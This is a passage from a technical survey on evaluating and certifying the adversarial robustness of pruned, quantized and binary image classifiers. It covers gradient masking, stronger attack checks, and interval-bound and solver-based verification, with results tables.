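| ResNet-18 | weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | none | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
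| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

The VGG-16 with binary weights and activations seemed more robust than any adversarially trained network of its time, but it had no robustness. Running the attack from 20 random starts lowered its score by 19 points to 59%, which still overstated its robustness.

The choice of $\beta$ is a compromise. If it is too large, the differences $p_k - y_k$ vanish, and if it is too small, the factor $\beta$ itself shrinks the gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan tried two ways to set it. One starts from the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, and sets $\beta$ to the inverse of its average singular value. It then lowers $\beta$ if necessary, so that the correct class's probability stays at least $\rho = 0.01$ below 1. For $d$ classes, this holds whenever

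$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho},$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference between the largest and smallest logits. For the logits 240, 120 and 60, the limit is 0.029. It shrinks them to about 7.1, 3.5 and 1.8 and lowers the correct class's probability to 0.97, which leaves a usable gradient. The other way searches, for each image, for the $\beta$ that maximizes the second derivatives of the loss, and it needs no hand-chosen threshold.

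A fixed factor is not an adequate substitute, because on adversarially trained networks $\beta = 0.1$ weakened PGD and raised measured accuracy by 12 to 14 points. Such a small factor makes the class probabilities nearly equal, so PGD probably pushes toward all the wrong classes instead of the closest one.

Binary networks can still be robust if they are adversarially trained. Gupta and Ajanthan trained three ResNet-18s with binary weights against seven-step PGD, and the networks scored between 41.3% and 42.8% under ordinary PGD. The better rescaling method lowered these scores by only 0.6 to 2.0 points, and lowered a full-precision network's score by 1.6 points, from 48.73% to 47.17%. After rescaling, the binary networks were about five to eight points less robust than the full-precision one, but gradient masking accounted for little of their measured robustness. Binary networks for ImageNet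 usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and include scaling factors, and ordinary PGD defeated these networks completely without rescaling.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a network masks its gradients.

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does more damage than one with full access.
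- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A network can mask its gradients without showing every sign. When Gupta and Ajanthan applied some of these tests to the binary ResNet-18, more steps didn't help the attack, and adversarial examples made on a full-precision network did more damage than those made on the binary network itself. Yet accuracy fell normally as the perturbation budget grew. They attribute this normal fall to the attack's random starting point, which moves the image even when the gradient is zero. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for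 defences that add random noise. The signs are good evidence of masking, but passing the tests is only weak evidence that a network is robust.

### Overestimated robustness in pruning papers

A pruned network with a fixed mask has no rounding steps, so its gradients exist wherever the dense network's do. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) took this as a reason to rely on gradient-based attacks, stating that gradient masking "is not an issue in the pruning setting". That is usually a fair assumption, but HYDRA's WideResNet on SVHN is probably an exception, since it looked robust to a single-step attack but its robustness collapsed under AutoAttack.

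Weak attacks are a more common problem. Of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, only nine were tested with AutoAttack in their original papers, although only a few are older than AutoAttack. The other 17 were tested mainly with PGD, in a few cases with fewer than ten steps. Even the authors who used AutoAttack often ran it on a few chosen networks and reported PGD for the rest.

Piras and colleagues compared published PGD figures with their own AutoAttack results. The next table shows the comparison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

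| Method | What it removes | Published sparsity | Re-tested sparsity | Published PGD accuracy | Re-tested AutoAttack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | weights | 93.75% | 90% | 47.00 | 43.68 | 3.3 |
| RobustBird | weights | 90% | 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.7 |
| RobustBird | weights | 95% | 95% | 47.53 | 44.60 | 2.9 |
| TwinRep | weights | 90% | 90% | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.4 |
| TwinRep | weights | 95% | 95% | 47.10 | 41.47 | 5.6 |
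| FlyingBird | weights | 90% | 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.5 |
| FlyingBird | weights | 95% | 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.5 |
| ADMM | filters | 50% | 50% | 45.00 | 42.68 | 2.3 |
| ADMM | filters | 93.75% | 90% | 39.00 | 37.30 | 1.7 |
| TwinRep | filters | 50% | 50% | 48.60 | 45.58 | 3.0 |

In two of the ADMM rows, the published networks were sparser than the re-tested ones and should have been less robust, so these rows probably understate the gap. The re-tests also involved new training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. For example, RobustBird's re-tested network was more robust at 95% sparsity than at 90%, and its gap was half as large.

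Dense networks also score lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the dense ResNet-18 scored 3.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. At 80% sparsity, the drop was 4.1 points for FlyingBird, 4.3 for RobustBird and 4.6 for FlyingBird+. In Fu and colleagues' results, the drop was 3.8 points for a dense ResNet-18 and 5.6 for a scratch ticket. So most of a four-point gap is what any adversarially trained ResNet-18 would lose, and only the extra one or two points could come from pruning. But many of the differences between methods are also one or two points, so a published PGD figure is still a poor basis for ranking them.

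### How the ranking changes with the budget

Most papers report robust accuracy at a single budget, usually 8/255. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. PGD and AutoAttack need a separate run for each budget on the curve, but a minimum-norm attack needs only one run, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class. Suppose a network misclassifies one of five clean images, and the smallest successful perturbations for the other four are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255. Its accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255.

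Piras and colleagues plotted robustness against perturbation budget for the CIFAR-10 networks pruned by HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird. They used a minimum-norm attack, tuning its settings for each network on 2,048 images and running it on the rest. HARP was the most robust at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird generally led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that most benchmarks use.

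HARP probably leads at small budgets because it has higher clean accuracy, which is where every curve starts. On ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, clean accuracy was 83.38% for HARP, 80.69% for FlyingBird and 76.74% for HYDRA. If attackers in a particular application can make only tiny changes, or much larger ones, the method that ranks best at 8/255 may not be the best choice.

### Does pruning make an ordinary network robust?

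Some researchers have claimed that pruning improves robustness without any adversarial training. That would be very convenient, since adversarial training takes most of the compute. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, gave a theoretical argument and experiments. The argument starts from a known bound. A perturbation $\delta$ cannot change the predicted class $y$ if

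$$\|\delta\| \le \min_{k \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the difference $f_y - f_k$ near the image. Guo and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the expected slope falls as a random mask removes more weights. However, removing weights can also shrink the numerator. Halving all the logits, for example, halves both the numerator and the slope and changes nothing. The theorem also treats the remaining weights as fixed, whereas in practice engineers retrain them after pruning.

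One study trained small MNIST networks and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, then pruned them in rounds. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a point and then fell, sometimes before clean accuracy did. The study used two fast gradient attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and two attacks that look for the smallest Euclidean perturbation. It didn't include a multi-step attack with a per-pixel limit, such as PGD.

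The gains were also small compared with those from adversarial training. Guo and colleagues tested two very sparse MNIST networks from earlier work. The first, a fully connected network with 98% of its weights removed, had 38% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, against 27% for its dense version. But the average Euclidean perturbation needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11. The second, a convolutional network with 99% of its weights removed, did worse than its dense version on both measures. Dangarikar and Merkel's adversarially trained MNIST networks kept about 91% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3.

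Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed pruning as a defence. They removed filters or layers from CIFAR-10 networks and fine-tuned them on clean images. Under FGSM at 8/255, this improved a ResNet-56 by up to 4.29 points, but a VGG16 lost 2.21 points. The other tests used blacked-out squares and corruptions such as blur, which measure a different kind of robustness because they aren't chosen to fool a particular network.

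Pruning raised the accuracy of Jordao and Pedrini's ResNet-56 under FGSM from 21.60% to only 25.28%. Scores this low are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan tested an ordinary full-precision ResNet-50 that had 21.64% accuracy under FGSM at the same budget, 0.69% under 20-step PGD, and 0.00% once they rescaled the logits. Jordao and Pedrini didn't report PGD results, and their gain would probably disappear under PGD.

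Merkle and colleagues ran a broader test, with four architectures, nine pruning methods and compression of up to 64 times. They attacked each pruned network directly with three attacks, which limited the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance and, for PGD, the largest change to any pixel. They criticized Guo's team for using a single budget and a single pruning method, and used four budgets for each attack. They found that moderate pruning often didn't reduce robustness and sometimes slightly increased it. But they set the budgets separately for each architecture, so that the smallest had no effect on the unpruned network and the largest fooled it on more than half the images. The tests therefore show whether pruning makes a vulnerable network slightly more or less vulnerable, not how well it resists attacks at a fixed budget such as 8/255. The team doesn't regard pruning as a defence.

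The clearest evidence against the claim comes from Jian and colleagues, whose pruned wide ResNet lost all its initial robustness when they fine-tuned it on clean images with the usual classification loss. Pruning can make an ordinary network robust when adversarial examples guide the choice of mask, but the robustness then comes from the adversarial examples.

### An order for the checks

No set of attacks can prove that a network is robust, but a few checks catch most of the errors described above. Those that need the least compute come first. Running them on 1,000 test images gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. The dense network should go through the same checks, so that its drop in measured robustness can be compared with the compressed network's.

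1. Run AutoAttack, then PGD with 20, 100 and 1,000 steps, and finally PGD with 20 random starts. For a rounded network, use the real rounding in the forward pass and the straight-through estimator in the backward pass. Accuracy should settle as steps and starts increase. A drop as large as the one from 27% to 18% in the binary ResNet-18 means that the attack is struggling, and more starts may not be enough.
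2. Run a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack with a large number of queries. If it does more damage than PGD, the gradients are misleading. The opposite result proves little. The ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations scored 21.45% under Square Attack and 8.57% under PGD, and its true robust accuracy was at most 0.03%.
3. Make adversarial examples on the dense network, and on the full-precision version of a quantized one, and test them on the compressed network. They should do less damage than direct attacks.
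4. Rescale the logits, choosing $\beta$ from the network itself. The ratio of logit differences in AutoAttack helps too, but it isn't always enough. Gupta and Ajanthan found that PGD with automatic step sizes and this ratio reduced the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.00%, but left 6.32% when the activations were binary as well.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the network assigns to a single class. No CIFAR-10 network can therefore have more than 10% robust accuracy on the test set at that budget. If the measured figure is higher, the attack is failing, and its result at 8/255 is unreliable too.
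6. Test the integer version that will run on the device. Integer arithmetic may round intermediate values differently from the simulation used in training. The adversarial images also need whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255, so round each perturbation to a whole level within the budget before the test.

The last check matters because output format alone can make an 8-bit network look robust. In 2026, Huckelberry and colleagues compared 8-bit and full-precision versions of a small CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training. Two of the attacks in the table query the network's confidence scores directly. The results for both come from Costa and Pinto's earlier study of the same architecture. The third is a transfer attack by Huckelberry's team, which runs PGD on a trained copy. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

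| Attack | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates gradients from queries) | 87.5 → 87.5 | 88.3 → 24.7 |
| Square Attack | 87.5 → 82.3 | 88.3 → 6.1 |
| PGD on a trained copy, 8/255 | 85.3 → 38.0 | 84.8 → 40.2 |

The 8-bit network looks far more robust than the full-precision one under the query attacks, but the two are about equally vulnerable to adversarial examples made by running PGD on a copy. The query attacks probably do worse because they rely on rounded confidence scores, as in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, which PGD on the copy doesn't use.

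The team's attack does almost as much damage to the full-precision network (last row), which suggests that the 8-bit network has no special weakness, only that the usual query attacks fail on it. The team instead concludes that its attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Attacks that use only the predicted class cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 6.5% and 13.0%, but with changes of about 0.08 per pixel, well beyond 8/255.

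The copy also made the test practical on slow devices. Collecting its training labels took 3.4 hours on the slowest of three microcontrollers, compared with at least 67.8 hours for Square Attack. The method was less effective on the task of detecting whether a person is in the picture, where PGD on the copy lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7%. Square Attack with a Euclidean budget did more damage there, so a deployed network should be tested with both kinds of attack. Engineers who built the network can use its full-precision weights instead of the copy, which should give a stronger test than an outsider could run.

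## Proving robustness of pruned and quantized networks

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction for an image, which a failed attack does not prove. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program finds a certificate. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

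The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy can be small or large. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One, trained to be provably robust, had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The other, trained adversarially, had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is probably more robust, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

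### Interval bounds through one layer

Interval bound propagation follows a whole range of images through the network at once. Each pixel becomes an interval with centre $\mu$ and radius $r = \epsilon$. A layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into new intervals with

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron reads two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, its weights are 1 and −0.5, its bias is −0.3 and the budget is 0.1. The centre is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the radius is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the neuron's value lies between −0.05 and 0.25. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves 0 to 0.25. The program repeats this for every layer and certifies the image if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

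These bounds are valid but loose, because the method treats each neuron separately. If two neurons both compute the value above and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.25 to 0.25. The bounds get looser with each layer. Certified training therefore computes the loss from the worst-case logits, which trains the network to keep its intervals narrow but usually lowers clean accuracy.

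### Certified accuracy after pruning

Sehwag and colleagues used their HYDRA method, which learns importance scores, with certified training instead of adversarial training. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and outputs the class that the network predicts most often. If the network predicts that class for a large enough share of the copies, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the output.

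They used 10,000 noisy copies per image, a noise level of 0.25, and a Euclidean budget of 110/255, which roughly covers changes of up to 2/255 at every pixel. With these settings, the winning class needs about 96% of the votes. They also tested CROWN-IBP, a training method based on interval bounds, at 2/255. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method and network | Weights (millions) | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
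|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, VGG16 | 15.3 | 82.1/61.1 | 83.4/60.7 | 83.1/59.9 | 77.1/54.4 |
| Smoothing, WideResNet-28-4 | 6.1 | 85.7/63.3 | 85.6/63.0 | 84.5/62.5 | 78.2/56.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, 7-layer network | 2.5 | 58.0/45.5 | 59.1/47.0 | 57.8/46.2 | 47.7/39.4 |
| CROWN-IBP, 4-layer network | 0.2 | 53.3/42.0 | 53.5/42.9 | 49.5/40.0 | 34.6/29.5 |

With smoothing, removing 90% of the weights lowered certified accuracy by less than half a point. With CROWN-IBP, the networks at 90% sparsity scored 0.9 and 1.5 points higher than the dense ones. The gain is probably real but smaller than in the table, because another experiment in the same paper gives 46.1% for the 7-layer network at 90% sparsity, only 0.6 points above the dense network.

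The learned scores made little difference for the 7-layer network at 90% sparsity, where magnitude pruning reached 46.9%. At 99%, they added 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on SVHN. But when Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) re-ran the SVHN experiment with the published code in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, magnitude pruning was ahead by 3.3 points at 99%.

Sehwag and colleagues also searched for certifiable subnetworks without fine-tuning. They used the smoothing loss to choose which half of the weights to remove from an adversarially trained VGG16. The resulting network had 63.6% certified accuracy, 2.5 points more than the VGG16 they had trained for smoothing. The same search in an ordinarily trained VGG16 gave 53.0%.

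Smoothing works on larger networks than interval bounds do, but a device that certifies its own predictions would have to run the network 10,000 times per image. That is far more computation than pruning saves. Interval bounds need only about two passes, one for the centres and one for the radii.

### Why fewer weights can tighten the bounds

Each weight increases the radius of the neuron's interval by the weight's absolute value times the radius of its input. Removing the weight of −0.5 in the earlier example changes the interval from [−0.05, 0.25] to [0.2, 0.4], which is a third narrower.

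The new interval also no longer crosses zero. Li and colleagues call a neuron unstable if its interval crosses zero, because the ReLU then passes some values through and replaces others with zero. An exact verifier can handle an unstable neuron by splitting the problem into two cases, so 30 unstable neurons can produce up to about a billion cases. Pruning tends to leave fewer unstable neurons, so the verifier finishes more proofs within its time limit.

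Li and colleagues tested this on a 7-layer convolutional network with about 0.7 million weights, the largest network their verifier could handle on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. They followed the lottery ticket procedure, removing a fifth of the remaining convolutional weights in each of 16 rounds. The verifier had 300 seconds per image. One version of the method also penalized unstable neurons during training. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

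| Training and budget | Dense | Magnitude pruning | Magnitude pruning with penalty | Channel pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 2/255 | 54.1/43.0 | 61.0/50.1 | 62.2/51.2 | 59.2/47.5 |
| Certified, 8/255 | 36.1/29.3 | 35.0/29.8 | 39.0/31.5 | 35.9/29.8 |
| Adversarial (single-step), 2/255 | 82.4/1.5 | 62.2/23.5 | 60.7/25.0 | 56.9/26.0 |

Pruning raised certified accuracy by up to eight points at 2/255 but by only about two at 8/255. In the adversarially trained network, it made many more images provable but lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 points. Li and colleagues explain that a network whose neurons are all stable is a linear function, so stability reduces what the network can learn.

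The gains are less certain than they look. The test used only 200 images, and Li and colleagues compared the best of 16 sparsities on those same images with a single dense network. The dense baseline was also weak. Melis and colleagues list a dense 7-layer network, trained with plain interval bounds, that reached 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255 on the full test set. That is higher than the certified accuracy of any pruned network in the table, so pruning may partly have made up for poor training.

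*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, where a network controls an agent such as a simulated robot. Pruning alone never lowers the certified robustness, but later training can enlarge the remaining weights and undo any gain. The theorem bounds how much an attacker can change the network's output, but doesn't guarantee that the pruned network still performs well. In one simulated walking task, robustness rose at first, then collapsed when pruning removed more than half the weights.

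### Why a proof may not survive rounding

A robustness proof for a full-precision network does not necessarily hold for its quantized version, because rounding changes the function the network computes. Using more bits doesn't always bring that function closer to the original. For example, 5/16 (0.3125) rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three, if ties round up. If the predicted class depends on whether this number is above 0.3, the prediction changes with two digits but not with one or three. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives a small network whose robustness also varies this way. For one input, the network is robust with one and three digits but vulnerable with two. For another, it is robust only with two.

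They then measured the effect on an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and about 53,000 weights, trained without adversarial examples. Their program translates the device's integer arithmetic into a logical formula that has a solution only if an attack exists. If a solver shows that it has no solution, the image is robust. They allowed changes of one or two pixel levels out of 255, and could compare all the networks on 244 images. All figures are percentages of these images.

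| Bits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust at full precision, vulnerable after rounding | Vulnerable at full precision, robust after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full precision | 94.7 | 91.4 | | |

For seven of the 244 images, the full-precision proof did not hold for the eight-bit network. Many of the failures at six bits are probably images that the rounded network misclassifies even without an attack, since its clean accuracy is 21 points lower. A gradient-based attack missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at seven bits but none at ten bits.

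Average robustness rose with the number of bits, although some individual images were robust at seven bits and vulnerable at nine and ten. *QEBVerif* (2022) also reports that networks with fewer bits tend to be less robust. It presents a way to bound the difference between the outputs of a network and its quantized version. This could extend some full-precision proofs to the quantized network, since a proof carries over if the full-precision network's correct logit leads by more than twice that bound everywhere within the perturbation budget.

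Exact proofs take a lot of computation. The solver's median time per image was 18 minutes at six bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at eight and almost 9 hours at ten. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) makes such solvers several orders of magnitude faster, but proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying a full-precision ReLU network.

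### Training with bounds on the integer network

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) computes interval bounds through the network's integer arithmetic. After a layer adds up its weighted inputs, it multiplies the sum by a fixed scale, rounds down and clips the result to the integer range. These steps never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to both ends of an interval gives bounds on the output. With a scale of 1/8, a sum between 37 and 58 becomes an integer between 4 and 7. Training uses the straight-through estimator for the rounding and gradually raises the perturbation budget from zero to four pixel levels.

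To verify a finished network, the program computes the bounds for an image. If they don't prove robustness, it searches for an adversarial example with PGD. If it finds none, it cuts the range of the most uncertain pixel in half and repeats these steps on both parts. This always ends with the right answer, because pixels are whole numbers and so there are only finitely many images. However, a budget of one level on MNIST can allow about $10^{374}$ of them, so Lechner and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds per image.

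Their 8-bit network had 99.2% clean accuracy and 95.6% certified accuracy on MNIST at four pixel levels, and 86.3% and 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST. The best earlier solver-based certified accuracies at four levels were 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST, on smaller networks. Most of the gain came from the training, since cutting the ranges reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images only from 19.23% to 18.51%. Four levels is a small budget, as the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 77 levels.

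The method mostly failed on CIFAR-10. Depending on the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the network had either 83.1% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, or 39.6% clean and 20.6% certified accuracy at 4/255. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the limited range of the integers, because the ends of the intervals reach the largest or smallest integer in that range, where the gradient is zero and training stops. They suggest adapting the range to the intervals instead of to the ordinary activations.

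### Exact verification of binary networks

Proofs about full-precision networks usually ignore floating-point errors. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) points out that attackers can exploit these errors to fool networks that an exact verifier has certified as robust. A network with binary weights and activations avoids this problem because each neuron just flips some of its inputs, counts how many are on, and compares the count with a threshold. The whole network can then be written as a logical formula, and Jia and Rinard adapted a solver to handle such counts directly.

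Verification time depends strongly on how the zeros are distributed across layers. Jia and Rinard trained two small MNIST networks with similar total sparsity (81% and 84%). Removing weights below a threshold left the first layer only 16% sparse, and verification took 756 seconds per image on average. A learned mask made every layer between 83% and 92% sparse, and verification took 0.002 seconds. Robust pruning methods such as HARP tend to keep small early layers fairly dense, so the layer sparsities that best preserve robustness may make it harder to prove.

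Jia and Rinard also penalized large thresholds, because small ones let the solver determine a neuron's output sooner. The table compares their 7-layer binary networks with an earlier team's 4-layer full-precision networks. Each cell lists clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD, verified accuracy and average verification time per image, in that order.

| Dataset and budget | Binary network | Full-precision network |
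|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46/95.47/91.68, 0.11 s | 98.68/95.13/94.33, 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36/87.90/77.59, 0.12 s | 97.33/92.05/80.68, 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35/38.22/30.49, 0.18 s | 61.12/49.92/45.93, 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00/26.41/22.55, 0.18 s | 40.45/26.78/20.27, 61 s |

On CIFAR-10, the binary network was 15 points worse at 2/255 and slightly better at 8/255. Its low clean accuracy makes it a poor classifier at either budget.

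The solver finished every binary case, so the verified figures are the true robust accuracies, and the PGD estimates were 4 to 10 points too high. The error was worse with the usual gradient estimate for binary activations, which is zero for large inputs. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way scored 22.79% under PGD, but its true robust accuracy was 11.13%. Jia and Rinard used a smoother gradient estimate and retuned it before each epoch to make PGD as strong as possible, which raised true robust accuracy to 20.08%. Training on adversarial examples found by the solver raised it to 22.55%.

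### Distillation for certified accuracy

Melis and colleagues, in their June 2026 paper, combine distillation with interval bounds. The student minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x),\, S(x')\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} ,$$

where $T(x)$ is an adversarially trained teacher's output on the clean image, $S(x')$ is the student's output on the attacked image and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss from the worst-case logits. True labels always reward a larger lead for the correct class, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes 0.8 and 0.1, the student's logits should differ by $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

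On CIFAR-10, the method reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it reached 40.06% and 28.19% at 1/255. These certified accuracies are only 0.3 to 0.5 points above those of the best earlier networks with ReLU activations. SortNet, which uses a different kind of layer, has a higher certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In a test with matched settings, the method beat CC-DIST, another distillation method, by 5.4 points at 2/255. But CC-DIST scored 4.8 points below its published result, so the re-run may account for much of this lead.

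The teacher and student have the same 7-layer design, so the method doesn't yet compress anything. A smaller or pruned student would be a natural next test. An engineer who needs a robustness proof for an 8-bit device should expect to use a network with at most a few million weights and to cover perturbations of around 2/255 on colour images. Certified training followed by pruning to about 90% sparsity is a reasonable start, but the final proof has to cover the integer network. If the full-precision proof leaves enough margin, a bound on the rounding error may be enough to extend it to that network.
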